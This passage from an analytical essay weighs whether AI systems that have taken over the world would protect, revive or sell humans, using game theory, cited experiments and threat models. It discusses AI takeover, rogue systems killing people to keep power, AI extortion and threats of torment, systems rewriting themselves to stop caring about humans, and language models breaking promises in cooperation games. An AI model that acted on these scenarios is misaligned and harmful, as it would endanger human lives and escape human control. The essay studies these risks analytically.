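Suppose the rescue takes 20 galaxies and each willing system would give up as many as 200, so c/b is 0.1. A lone system is certain to act. With two systems, the chance that neither acts is 1%. With ten, the chance that nobody acts is about 8%, and it approaches 10% as the number grows. Each system's chance of acting falls from 90% with two systems to 23% with ten, because each relies more on the others.

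The chance that nobody acts is never higher than c/b. If each system values human survival at a thousand times what a rescue would take, that chance is below 0.1% however many systems there are. The danger is much greater when systems care barely enough to act. If each would give up as many as 25 galaxies for a rescue that takes 20, c/b is 0.8, and five such systems would all wait 76% of the time.

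But having more systems also makes it more likely that at least one is willing to carry out the whole rescue alone. The table combines the two effects, on the assumption that each system independently has a 20% chance of being willing and that willing systems know how many others there are.

| Number of systems | At least one is willing | Rescue happens if each willing system would give up 200 galaxies | Rescue happens if each would give up 25 |
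|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| 10 | 89% | 88% | 47% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 91% | 21% |

If willing systems care a lot, the dilemma hardly matters, and adding more systems makes a rescue more likely. If they care barely enough to act, the chance of a rescue peaks at about 51% with six systems, then falls towards 20% as more are added.

Systems that think alike might avoid this problem without communicating. Each could reason that the others will choose as it does, and pick the probability of acting that would be best if they all used it. For five systems that would each give up 25 galaxies, the chance that none acts would then fall from 76% to 10%. Diekmann considers this reasoning, known as superrationality, but points out that it isn't an equilibrium. A system that could choose independently of the others would do better by waiting. The reasoning suits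 copies of one system better than systems from rival companies.

### What people and language models do

People seem to do better than the theory predicts. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as expected, but that larger groups were more likely to have a volunteer, contrary to the theory. In Kopányi-Peuker's experiment, everyone in a group received €10 if anyone volunteered, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. At the higher cost, the theory predicts a volunteer in 28% of groups of three and 21% of groups of fifteen. In fact, 41% of the groups of three had one, as did every group of fifteen or more.

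One explanation is that people choose somewhat at random, so a large group nearly always includes somebody who acts. Very capable AI systems may choose less randomly, and could therefore behave more as the pessimistic prediction describes. Differences in how much the systems care might help, because one that cared much more than the rest would have less reason to risk leaving it to the others.

Experiments with current models give mixed evidence. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) had copies of small open models play the volunteer's dilemma for 200 rounds, both before and after post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. When volunteers gave up an eighth of the benefit, raw models volunteered 81% of the time and fully trained ones 46%. When they gave up seven eighths, the rates were 70% and 34%. Training a model to be a good assistant therefore doesn't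 guarantee that it will volunteer. But these models were playing for points, and a system might behave differently if it cared about the outcome.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five models in a game where six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared total in each of ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120, they may lose everything they have kept. Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share whenever there was any risk of loss. Four also contributed when there was no risk, so they seem to have been following a habit of fair division more than calculating what they would gain.

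Such a habit would be useful for saving humans, but competition could remove it. Within any group, a player who contributes less keeps more. When Huynh and colleagues modelled a population of six agents that copied whoever earned more, the model that contributed least became more common, and groups succeeded less often. In larger populations with randomly mixed groups, a model that contributed exactly its share did best at moderate and high risk. A handful of powerful AI systems would be more like the population of six. In mixed groups, a single agent's shortfall in the last round could also make the whole group miss the target.

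### Choosing a guardian

Systems that can communicate can solve the volunteer's dilemma simply by choosing one guardian. Once the others are sure not to act, the guardian knows that people will die unless it does, and it would rather act at a loss to itself than let them die. Kopányi-Peuker notes that a game with n players has n equilibria of this kind, one for each possible volunteer. In a related result about accountability, *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves that when more than two agents make a decision, the only way to avoid spreading responsibility among them is to elect one agent to decide alone.

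Every system would prefer another to be the guardian, so they might delay choosing. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment in which one person in each group of three had to make an investment within two minutes that would benefit all three. About 84% of the groups managed it, but roughly two thirds of those did so only at the last moment. A rescue that began at the last moment would probably fail, because shelters for billions of people take time to build. The systems could draw lots early, or the others could compensate the guardian. If protecting humans meant giving up 20 galaxies, five systems could give up four each.

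They would also have to trust the guardian. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) found that language models broke their public promises in the volunteer's dilemma 35% to 41% of the time, with no clear trend as groups grew from three agents to ten. If a guardian broke its promise and nobody noticed in time, people would die even though several other systems were willing to save them. A second system could stand by to take over, as long as the guardian didn't start relying on it.

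### Contracts and who signs them

If no system cares enough to protect humans alone, the systems need a way to make one another contribute. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of encouraging cooperation. They told language models to maximise their own points in games with two or three players, and recent models nearly always refused to cooperate when a game lasted only one round. Contracts that attached payments to the players' choices recovered about 80% of the possible gains from cooperation. A mediator that could act for the players recovered about 70%, while showing players one another's records recovered at most 32%. But contracts can still fail, because everyone refusing to sign remains an equilibrium.

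A natural contract for saving humans would require each system to pay only if enough others signed. If the contract needs every signature, nobody can free-ride, but one refusal ruins it. If each system has a 99% chance of signing, five systems will all sign about 95% of the time, but a thousand almost never will. Forethought considers a contract that needs only 90% of a thousand people to sign. Each would pay $1 and get something they value at $9 or more, but in the equilibrium Forethought calculates, the contract takes effect only about a third of the time. People hold back because they hope enough others will sign without them. A few AI systems would gain less from sharing the cost than many would, but they could arrange it much more easily.

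Perfect enforcement doesn't solve this problem, because a contract binds only those who sign it. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, studied agents who first decide whether to join the negotiations and then bargain without difficulty. The outcome could still be extremely inefficient. An efficient outcome was also possible, but even a tiny cost of taking part could prevent it. Hong and Lim (2016) found in laboratory experiments that people did less well than they could have, but better than Dixit and Olson predicted, particularly in larger groups.

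Saijo and Yamato (2008), in *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*, illustrate the temptation to stay out of a shared scheme with two agents. If both join, one pays 2 units and the other 3, and they share a public good of 5 units. An agent that stays out keeps its money and still enjoys what the other buys, and in this example each agent does better by staying out if the other joins. Saijo and Yamato also show that the conditions under which everyone wants to join become rarer as the number of agents grows.

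Their public good can come in any amount, whereas a rescue with half the resources it needs might save nobody. This threshold can reduce free-riding. Suppose a rescue takes 20 galaxies and each of five systems would give up at most 4.5. Any four could supply only 18, so the rescue fails if even one stays out. If each would give up ten, any two could supply all 20, and every system can hope to be one of the three that contribute nothing. Systems that care more are therefore better able to save humans, but each has more reason to leave the rescue to the others.

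### Free-riding by very capable agents

Greater intelligence might make contracts easier to write and enforce, but Forethought points out that it also allows a new kind of free-riding. A system that expected others to organise a rescue could modify itself to stop caring about humans, so the organisers would have no reason to ask it for a contribution. If every system did this, none would still want people to live. The problem would be worse if systems could inspect one another's minds, because a system could then prove that it had stopped caring.

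The organisers could promise in advance to include every system that had ever cared, even if it no longer did, and to abandon the deal if any of them refused. Systems would then have no reason to make themselves stop caring, but they might do so before the organisers could make that promise. A slightly caring system would also take a risk by changing itself, because it might keep a few galaxies but lose the people it had wanted to save. This risk should deter a system that expects the others to change too, but not one that is confident the others will contribute.

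Forethought thinks a government that can collect taxes is currently the best solution. A joint successor to all the AI systems could also solve the problem. In the example with a thousand systems, a successor that gave their aims equal weight would value human survival at 200 galaxies, so it would readily use 20 to secure it. But before the merger, each system would still be tempted to drop its concern for humans and rely on the others to keep theirs. Without such a successor, a government would need enough support for the tax, which it might not get if most systems were indifferent to humans.

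Common ownership of the Earth could avoid the need to collect contributions. Ellingsen and Paltseva argue in *Confining the Coase Theorem* (2016) that agents may underfund a public good when they can stay out of negotiations, but that this can be avoided if they don't individually own everything they might use. Suppose a thousand AI systems owned the Earth jointly, and nobody could build there without the consent of all. A builder would then have to compensate every system that cared about humans. If each valued human survival at a fifth of a galaxy, the builder would have to give up at least 200 galaxies to gain about 20, so it wouldn't build, and humans would be safe without anyone funding a rescue. With only five such systems, the builder could get their consent for little more than one galaxy and would still gain by building.

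## Do more AI systems also bring more that would harm humans?

Each additional AI system could care about humans, but it could also want to hurt them or stand to gain from their deaths. The damage a single harmful system can do depends on the kind of protection the others provide.

*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) distinguishes public goods by how individual efforts combine. Ordinarily the efforts add up, as when many systems each give up part of a galaxy for a rescue. With a best-shot good, such as a new vaccine, only the greatest effort counts, since one laboratory's success is enough for everyone. With a weakest-link good, only the smallest effort counts, as a sea wall protects an island only as well as its lowest stretch.

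Reviving people from records is close to a best-shot good, because one system that has an intact copy and would use it is enough, and copies are easy to hide in many places. Shielding living people is closer to a weakest-link good. They all live on one planet, and any capable system might be able to release a pathogen there, so a single system may kill everyone even if ninety-nine others leave people alone.

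Theory predicts that people free-ride least on weakest-link goods, where any one person's lapse ruins the result and so no one can leave the work to others. It predicts that they free-ride most on best-shot goods, where one person's effort can be enough. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments strongly confirmed this. AI systems that care slightly about humans might therefore be more reliable at restraining their own factories than at organising a rescue that another system could carry out. But a hostile or indifferent system loses nothing it values when the protection fails, so it has no such reason to do its part.

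### A protector and no attacker

Suppose each of n systems independently has probability p of caring about humans and probability h of being hostile, and is otherwise indifferent. Suppose also that one caring system can protect humans from any number of indifferent ones, but one hostile system always wipes humans out. Humans then survive if at least one system cares and none is hostile.

The chance that no system is hostile is (1 − h)^n. This includes the case where every system is indifferent, which has probability (1 − p − h)^n and in which people die anyway. Subtracting it leaves the chance that people survive:

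(1 − h)^n − (1 − p − h)^n

If each system has a 10% chance of caring about humans (p) and a 2% chance of attacking them (h), the chance that at least one cares and none attacks is 10% with one system, 38% with five and 54% with ten. It peaks at about 60% with 17 systems, then falls to 36% with fifty and 13% with a hundred. The first few systems mainly make it likelier that at least one cares. Once one probably does, adding more mostly raises the risk of an attack.

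A few extra systems raise people's chance of survival even if hostility is much more common than caring. If p is 2% and h is 10%, the chance rises from 2% with one system to about 7% with nine. This is because people die anyway when no system cares, so a hostile system changes the outcome only if another system would have saved them.

These figures change a great deal if the same causes influence how several systems behave, as they probably would for systems with similar training. In the table, each system's chances stay at 10% and 2%, but what the systems have in common varies.

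| Number of systems | Caring and hostility both independent | All hostile or none | All able to care or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 38% | 41% | 9% |
| 10 | 54% | 65% | 8% |
| 17 | 60% | 82% | 7% |
| 50 | 36% | 98% | 4% |

If hostility has a single cause that affects every system or none, extra systems add no danger, and the chance of survival rises towards 98% as their number grows. In the reverse case, training can make either every system care about humans or none, but each system could turn hostile independently. Extra systems then add only danger, which makes this the worst case for the argument from many systems.

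### Where hostility could come from

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define spite as wanting, for its own sake, to frustrate what others want, at least in some conditions. They suggest four ways in which training could produce it:

- A reputation for hurting others even at a loss makes rivals give way, so training could reward an agent for really being like that.
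- In a contest that only the top scorer wins, lowering a rival's score works as well as raising one's own.
- An AI that learns from human examples could copy people who take revenge when they gain nothing from it.
- An AI could learn something useful, such as punishing cheats, and generalise it badly.

If companies train their AIs in similar contests, or on similar human examples, those AIs would tend to share the resulting spite. Hostility caused by bad generalisation could vary more between systems. So hostility probably has both shared and separate causes, which would put the real case between the columns of the table.

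Macé and colleagues note that a general wish to harm others is rare in humans. But vengefulness is found everywhere, and hostility towards other groups is fairly widespread and has played a large part in genocides. These two traits seem more worrying because people who resisted a takeover would be a separate group from the AI systems and, in the systems' view, would have attacked them.

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt considers active motives to kill people "pretty unlikely". He estimates perhaps an 8% chance that such motives would cause many deaths after a takeover, including the 4% chance of extinction. People feature heavily in an AI's training, so it could end up with strange preferences about them. But he expects that an AI that reflected on its preferences would probably end up caring about something less specific than the condition of the people now alive. The same reasoning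 makes it less likely that an AI would be kind to them.

Greenblatt's 4% applies to the whole takeover, not to each system. If it is the chance that at least one of five independent systems is hostile enough to kill everyone, each system has about a 0.8% chance of being that hostile. With p still at 10%, five systems then give people a 40% chance of survival, compared with 41% if hostility were impossible. Deliberate hostility therefore lowers the chance of survival only slightly with as few separate lineages as there are now, but would lower it much more with dozens.

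### Defence and unequal power

The formula is too pessimistic because it assumes that a hostile system always succeeds. If each hostile system independently had only a one-in-ten chance of getting past the defenders, fifty systems with p at 10% and h at 2% would give a 90% chance of survival instead of 36%. The caring systems could also deter an attack by threatening to destroy something the hostile system values.

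Systems that are indifferent to humans might help defend them against spiteful ones, because a system that enjoys frustrating everybody threatens indifferent systems too. Macé and colleagues explain that a spiteful agent is less averse to war than others are, because it counts its opponent's losses as gains. The other systems would therefore have good reason to disarm it early. They would have less reason to act against a system that hated only humans and dealt fairly with everyone else. Spite can also weaken the defence by making it harder for well-meaning systems to form an alliance.

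Unequal power favours hostile systems if destroying people is easier than protecting them. A system with a thousandth of all power might be able to make a pathogen but not a shelter for eight billion people. In that case, the formula would include weak hostile systems but not weak caring ones. Shelters and hidden uploads would reduce this imbalance.

### Killing without hostility

An AI system could kill people without hating them, if their deaths helped it gain or keep power. Some systems may try to take over and fail before any succeeds. Greenblatt points out that a large number of different rogue AIs makes it likelier that one of them would benefit from mass death, for example from a pandemic. He also expects weaker AIs to kill a larger fraction of people, because they would find it harder to be sure of winning otherwise. An AI that had seized power but didn't yet dominate completely might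 kill most people to keep that power. But an AI that needed human allies for a while would have a reason to kill fewer.

Extra copies of a system with the same values don't make it likelier that some system cares about humans, but they can make a disaster likelier. One copy of an indifferent system might be running a government ministry while another hides on a few stolen servers, and only the second might gain from a pandemic. If the copies can't coordinate, the number of chances for such a disaster depends on how many systems go rogue and in what circumstances, while the number of chances for a protector depends on how many value systems there are. There could easily be thousands of times more chances for a disaster than for a protector.

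Wars between AI systems could also kill people. Any two rivals could go to war, for example because they disagree about who would win, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of systems. Five systems make 10 pairs, ten make 45 and fifty make 1,225. If each pair had an independent 1% chance of a war that wiped out humanity, the chance of at least one such war would be 1% with two systems, about 10% with five and 36% with ten.

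This calculation probably exaggerates the danger. Systems in an alliance don't fight separate wars, and a system that attacks one rival has to consider what the rest will do. A world with fifty weak systems could even be more peaceful than one with two strong ones. But a caring system can't protect people just by staying out of a war, because the fallout, pathogens and waste heat would spread into its territory.

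### How caring creates hostages

Once a powerful AI system openly cares about humans, others can demand resources from it by threatening to harm people. They would gain nothing from such threats if no powerful system valued those people. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes this risk for an AI that controls valuable resources and tries to satisfy human preferences. Another AI could extort it by threatening to do whatever would most effectively violate those preferences, such as killing people.

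In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish threats from moral trade. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. If Alice threatens to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her resources, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed, whether or not he gives in. In a trade, both sides can agree that the arrangement makes nothing worse.

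They worry that threats could cancel the gains from trade, even if very few are carried out. On many moral views, bad things count for more than good ones, and some bad things may also take fewer resources to produce. If a given amount of resources can do a hundred times as much harm as good, threats carried out with 1% of all resources would outweigh all the good done with the other 99%.

Systems that care about humans could lose heavily to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that those with the right moral views may be less willing to threaten others, so they would tend to lose resources to extortion without gaining any from it. If they lost enough, they could no longer compensate the systems whose factories endanger people.

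More systems also mean more possible extortionists. Suppose a caring group would give up as many as 200 galaxies to keep humans alive, and forty systems that could each kill the humans demand six galaxies apiece. Any one demand is well within the group's limit, but the forty demands total 240 galaxies. Meeting thirty-nine of them would be useless if the fortieth system carried out its threat, so the group would refuse them all. The extortionists would do better to coordinate and ask for less, but each would want the others to be the ones who lower their demands.

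### Refusing to give in

The most obvious answer is for caring systems to commit themselves never to give in. Suppose a threat brings its maker D if the target gives in and loses it c if it has to carry the threat out. Making the threat is worthwhile only if the chance that the target gives in is above

c / (D + c)

Suppose an extortionist demands 100 galaxies and would lose one galaxy by carrying out its threat to kill everyone. On average, it would gain from making the threat if the chance of the carers giving in were above 1 in 101. To deter it, the carers would have to refuse more than 99% of the time, and the extortionist would have to know that.

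Refusal works less well against a system that would gain from killing people. If it could get 20 galaxies' worth of extra growth by building over the Earth, c is negative, and it will build whether or not the caring systems refuse. Compensating it is then an ordinary trade and may be the only way to save anyone. But a system that only pretended to want the Earth would make the same demand, and Baumann considers it quite difficult to tell threats from trade. A caring system would let people die if it refused too often, and would attract more demands if it gave in too easily.

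Baumann also warns that a refusal to give in leaves extortionists worse off, so they might punish it to discourage others from adopting the same policy. They would do this by harming what the carer really values, in this case people.

Both sides could also rush to commit first. *The Commitment Races problem* argues that agents who choose actions by expected consequences want to commit as soon as possible, and that committing too soon can be disastrous. In an example from *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, each side commits to a severe threat before looking at what the other has done. Neither can then back down or give in, so both carry out their threats. The post argues that superintelligences could avoid this, and questions whether they would really be under such pressure to commit quickly. But people could already be dead if even one early system had committed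 before thinking the problem through.

### Giving threats a harmless target

Baumann's own proposal leaves the extortionist no worse off. An agent adds a surrogate goal, something pointless that it now cares about as much as what it already wanted to protect. His example is preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead of killing someone. The agent may still hand over resources, but if it refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, the result is a harmless sphere.

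Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested this idea on older language models, including GPT-4. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and tried to get the models to respond to both in the same way. Just explaining the goal in the prompt worked badly. Fine-tuning worked much better, and so did a procedure with three prompts. The first detects a threat to burn money, the second translates it into the ordinary threat, and the third asks the model to respond without mentioning surrogate goals. This procedure also had the fewest side effects. When money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' responses by at most 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

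Surrogate goals face several difficulties after a takeover:

- The extortionist has to believe that the new goal is real. Baumann thinks AIs might manage this by running faithful simulations of each other, or by having the goal from the start.
- The two threats must be about equally attractive to make, and Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, points out that in most settings at least one side won't know exactly how they compare.
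- The agent may later want to drop the surrogate goal, or protect it with yet another one. Yudkowsky thinks this defeats the idea, while Baumann thinks the agent could commit itself to making no further changes.

Surrogate goals are even harder to use when several systems care about the same humans. Baumann imagines that Alice's relatives also want her to live, and that each adopts a different surrogate goal. An extortionist may then still prefer to threaten Alice's life, because that puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat against one surrogate goal puts pressure on only one person. Five AI systems that care about the same humans are in the same position as Alice's relatives. They would need to coordinate their surrogate goals, and Baumann doesn't know how they could. Oesterheld and colleagues also leave threats that involve three parties unsolved.

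A related approach changes what happens when both sides refuse to back down. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study agreements that leave every party at least as well off as it would have been without one, however the parties would have played. In their example, a version of Chicken, each player can dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3.

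The players agree to write their moves on paper first, and what they write determines what they do. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery in which they crash only five times in twelve, which is worth −2 to each. If one writes "dare" and the other "swerve", they get 5 and 3 respectively. If both write "swerve", each gets 4. Every new payoff is halfway between the old one and 5, so the players have no reason to choose differently from before. These payoffs are possible because one player can also concede completely, which gives the two of them more to share.

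If the crash is a war that kills everyone on Earth, such an agreement would more than halve the danger from a given standoff. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that if outsiders are willing to bet on the result, such an agreement exists in nearly every game where the players' interests aren't exactly opposed. Almost the only case this excludes is a system that wanted only human deaths facing one that wanted only human survival. But the method requires joint commitments that everyone can rely on, and systems able to make those would already have avoided many of the wars.

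The systems could also ban threats by law. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that all sides would accept such a law or that it would last. Systems that gain from extortion would lose by it, and indifferent systems might not think it worth enforcing because they have less to fear from threats. A system that wants paperclips can at worst be left without any, whereas a system that cares about people has to fear their suffering as well as their deaths.

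### Outcomes worse than death

Greenblatt thinks an AI might threaten to harm humans to extort someone who cares about them, and that this would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. An extortionist has a reason to make its threat as terrible as possible if the target is stubborn. Killing people is a weak threat if they were likely to die anyway, so the extortionist might threaten to keep them alive and hurt them. Vengeful systems might hurt people this way without demanding anything. Macé and colleagues mention that some human belief systems include eternal torment for sinners, which goes far beyond what is useful for deterrence.

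Some people would therefore prefer fewer systems, even though more would give humanity a better chance of survival. In the original example, going from one system to five raises the chance that people survive from 10% to 38%, and the chance that at least one system is hostile from 2% to about 10%. If every hostile system tormented people instead of killing them, one system would be better for anyone who thought torment was more than about 3.6 times as bad as survival is good, counting death as zero. If only one hostile system in ten tormented people, that threshold would be about 35 times.

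These sums leave out threats, for which nobody has a good estimate. Moorhouse and MacAskill say there is little public writing about threats, partly because learning about them can make them more likely. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill guesses that if humanity survives, the future will achieve 5% to 10% of its potential value. That figure leaves out the risk of suffering on a vast scale, an omission he calls "a big caveat", and he thinks that threats could make the future worse than nothing if they aren't prevented.

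## Could later AI systems, or minds elsewhere, save or revive humans?

The possible protectors discussed so far are all AI systems that people built and that held power soon after the takeover. If these come from only about five separate lineages, there are few candidates. Other candidates include AI systems that arise later, alien civilisations, and humans in other parts of a very large universe who kept control of their AI. Aliens would be more independent of the existing systems than a sixth AI company would be, because a shared training method could make every system on Earth indifferent to people but would have no effect on whether aliens cared about strangers.

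Many of these helpers would arrive long after people had died, so they could only bring them back.

### What someone could rebuild

With stored genomes and some way to grow embryos, a later system could bring back the human species. It couldn't bring back particular people, since even identical twins, with almost the same DNA, are different people. The new humans would need someone to raise them, and they would know about earlier humans only through whatever the AI had kept. This might satisfy someone who mainly wants humanity to continue, but it wouldn't help someone who doesn't want their children to die.

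A system could use a dead person's writings, photographs and recordings to create a likeness, such as a model that talks as the person did. The person's friends might take a while to notice the difference. But such records leave out most of a person. Ten million words, far more than most people ever write, take up about 60 megabytes. Storing a single bit for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, would take about 12.5 terabytes, some 200,000 times as much. Much of that may have nothing to do with who someone is, but many different people could still have written the same letters.

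A preserved or scanned brain might contain the person. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, and 70.5% agreed that long-term memories rest mainly on which neurons connect and how strongly. The neuroscientists didn't agree on which physical details matter or at what scale. If the majority is right, someone could in principle read memories from a brain that no longer works, as long as its structure is intact.

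One way to keep that structure is aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes the tissue chemically and then cools it. The company 21st Century Medicine won a prize from the Brain Preservation Foundation with this method. In samples from all over the brains of laboratory animals, researchers could trace nerve fibres back from their synapses over long distances without finding a break. As of 2025, no one had shown the same in several donated human brains, or managed it without aldehydes, even in animals. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) asked specialists when each would happen.

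Aldehydes lock brain tissue in place, so reviving someone preserved with them would probably mean scanning the brain and running a copy. Tissue preserved without aldehydes might one day work again. In one experiment, nematode worms that had learned a behaviour before cryopreservation still showed it after revival. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, co-written by someone who ran that experiment, cautions that nobody has independently replicated it and that a worm has about 300 neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human brain. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* reports that 27.9% of doctors found it plausible that preserving people could allow some form of revival, and 47% found it implausible.

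Brain mapping has much further to go. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with roughly half a billion synapses. A human brain has more than a million times that volume, and turning a wiring map into a working copy would take further work.

An AI that controlled a planet's industry wouldn't be limited to these methods. But it would have to reach people before heat, war or decay destroyed their brains. Cryonics organisations have already preserved several hundred people, mostly in liquid nitrogen, which somebody has to keep topping up.

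### A rescue that can wait

A record of someone's brain needs only one system that wants to use it, and that system could turn up a million years later.

The record has to last that long. Suppose accidents destroy 1% of all copies each century. A lone copy has an even chance of lasting about 7,000 years. If a keeper stores five copies in different places and replaces any lost ones at the end of each century, the chance of losing all five in the same century is one in ten billion. Over a billion years, that adds up to about 0.1%. Accidents are therefore manageable, but the keeper might delete all five copies to use the storage for something else.

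Later AI systems would add little chance of rescue if they all descended from indifferent ones, because they would mostly inherit the indifference. New chances would come mainly from aliens. Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't be shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders. If the AI met fifty alien civilisations as it expanded, and each had an independent 1% chance of caring, the chance that at least one did would be about 40%. If nine in ten of those species had lost control to indifferent AIs of their own, the chance would fall to about 5%. Nobody knows how many such meetings there would be, if any.

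A long wait also gives cruel systems more chances to get hold of the records. If one owner revives people kindly and another revives the same people to torment them, the first owner's kindness doesn't undo the torment. Anyone who fears torment much more than death might prefer to leave no record.

### Would it be the same person?

Soares says most people he meets doubt that an upload would be them. If industry destroyed their bodies and somebody later ran a backup of their brains, most would say they had died.

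People who doubt that a copy would be the person who died have a good reason, because a scan can produce two copies as easily as one. Both would wake with the same memories and then lead separate lives, so they can't both be that person, and neither has a better claim than the other. And if the scan left the original unharmed, she would hardly agree that killing her now would take nothing from her.

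Others think memories and character make people who they are. They can answer that the body replaces most of its atoms over the years, and that having two successors is strange but surely not as bad as having none. More facts about brains might show whether a copy would remember anything, but they wouldn't settle this disagreement. It also isn't obvious that a digital copy would be conscious. For people who don't count a copy as the same person, revival adds no chance of survival, however many AI systems might attempt it.

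### Selling people to aliens

Yudkowsky sometimes mentions the possibility that an AI will store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later. He thinks this covers nearly all the hopes and fears people should have about such distant rescues, without raising stranger ideas that he doesn't expect them to reason about correctly.

An AI wouldn't need to care about humans to sell scans of their brains. One that wanted only paperclips might scan people's brains in case it later met someone who would trade paperclips for them. Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, thinks friendly aliens might buy the scans and give the revived people a small part of their territory to live in. He stresses that this wouldn't be a deal between humans and the AI. Humans would have lost their whole share of the universe and would be relying on the competence and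 compassion of strangers.

Making and keeping the scans makes sense for the AI if the chance of finding a buyer, multiplied by what the buyer would give in exchange, is more than the AI gives up to make them. Greenblatt guessed that uploading everyone would take about a trillionth of all resources, which is a fiftieth of a galaxy, or about two billion stars. With a 10% chance of finding a buyer, the AI would want at least 20 billion stars in exchange, or two and a half for each person alive today.

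The AI could use fewer resources by keeping only a sample of people and letting everyone else die. A curious buyer might be satisfied with a thousand people and a good library. Scanning everyone makes sense only if the AI expects buyers who want to rescue each individual. Those buyers would need proof that the people had really lived, because the AI could invent convincing humans with far fewer resources. They might also hesitate to buy, in case a reputation for generous offers encouraged other AIs to collect victims.

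The AI would also have to be patient. Matolcsi (2024) estimates in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, since closer ones would already have reached Earth. Even if the AI and the aliens travelled towards each other at nearly the speed of light, they wouldn't meet for about 50 million years.

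One of Greenblatt's commenters at Redwood Research gave a 5–10% chance that trade with aliens, in person or at a distance, would lead an AI to keep humans around. The commenter thought this would require aliens who would be sad that humans in particular were gone, even if a trillion happy beings lived somewhere else, and that general kindness wouldn't be enough.

### Trade without contact

In acausal trade, the two sides never make contact and instead predict each other. The blog Slate Star Codex explains it with two players in separate rooms, each of whom has perfect copies of both their brains. Each can run the whole negotiation alone and be sure that the other has reached the same conclusion. They can then cooperate without trusting each other or exchanging a message.

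Soares thinks people mistake this kind of reasoning for friendliness. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An AI that wants paperclips will cooperate if the other player's choice depends on its own, because that gets it more paperclips. It will betray a rock with "cooperate" written on it, because the rock's move is the same whatever the AI does.

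Soares argues that people who release an AI can't trade with it unless they can tell whether it would keep its side of the deal. They would have to understand its mind thoroughly, including any part it had arranged to mislead them. Anyone who could do that could probably have built a friendly AI instead. So somebody else would have to make the trade for the people who lose control.

### Matolcsi's simulations

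David Matolcsi suggests that the "somebody else" could be humans, or creatures like them, in a world where things went better, either in a distant region of space or in another branch of reality. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics holds that chance events split the universe into branches that all exist.

1. A civilisation that kept control of its AI settles much of its universe. It spends a small fraction of its resources on simulating societies that are about to build very powerful AI.
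2. It makes the simulations good enough to fool an AI that has just become able to take over the world, but hasn't yet built far more capable successors.
3. When a simulated AI takes over, the civilisation watches. To pass the test, the AI must prevent other dangerous AIs, leave people unharmed, and change its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to work out whether its world is real.
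4. An AI that passes gets ten planets in the real universe. An AI that fails gets, at best, a server to run on.
5. An AI that has taken over a real world can't rule out that it is being tested, so it spares people as well. Later it may become sure that its world is real, but by then it has bound itself.

An AI that simply wants as many planets as possible gives up one planet by sparing people if its world is real, and gains ten if it is in a test. If q is its probability of being in a test, it should spare people when

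10q > 1 − q

which means when q is above one in eleven. Matolcsi expects q to be much higher than that, because successful civilisations could run many more simulations than there are real worlds at this stage.

The number of planets the AI received would depend on how it treated people. Matolcsi would deduct something for each person it killed, but would still give it two planets if it permanently left some humans alive and free. Uploading people would also earn it two planets, provided the uploads were conscious. Improving life on Earth could earn it ten more, if the inhabitants didn't really object. The AI would have to guess these terms, but Matolcsi thinks that is not a fundamentally harder problem than guessing which answers its human trainers would reward.

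The plan does little to prevent deaths during the takeover. An AI could gain a whole universe by being first, so the offer of a few planets wouldn't stop it from launching a nuclear attack if that made success more likely.

Soares had argued against several similar ideas in 2022, saying that an AI could tell the real world from any simulation people can run today, for instance by solving problems that need enormous computing power or by watching a real stock market respond to its trades. Matolcsi accepts this, but says it doesn't apply to a civilisation that has settled much of a universe and can interfere with the simulated AI's thinking.

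Another idea was for humans to ask the AI for half the universe and use some of it to reward simulated copies of the AI. Soares showed that this fails because, if humans give back 1% of the universe, the AI ends up with 51% when it could have kept everything. Matolcsi's plan avoids this problem because humans ask for one planet and the reward comes from a different world.

Soares also wrote that there is no particular reason to think simulators would reward kindness to humans. They might reward an AI for pursuing its own goals well, or for filling the universe with molecular corkscrews. Matolcsi replied that the successful descendants of people like us are obvious candidates to simulate this moment in history, and that many of them would want people like us spared. He published the plan partly so that a future AI could find it and count it as evidence.

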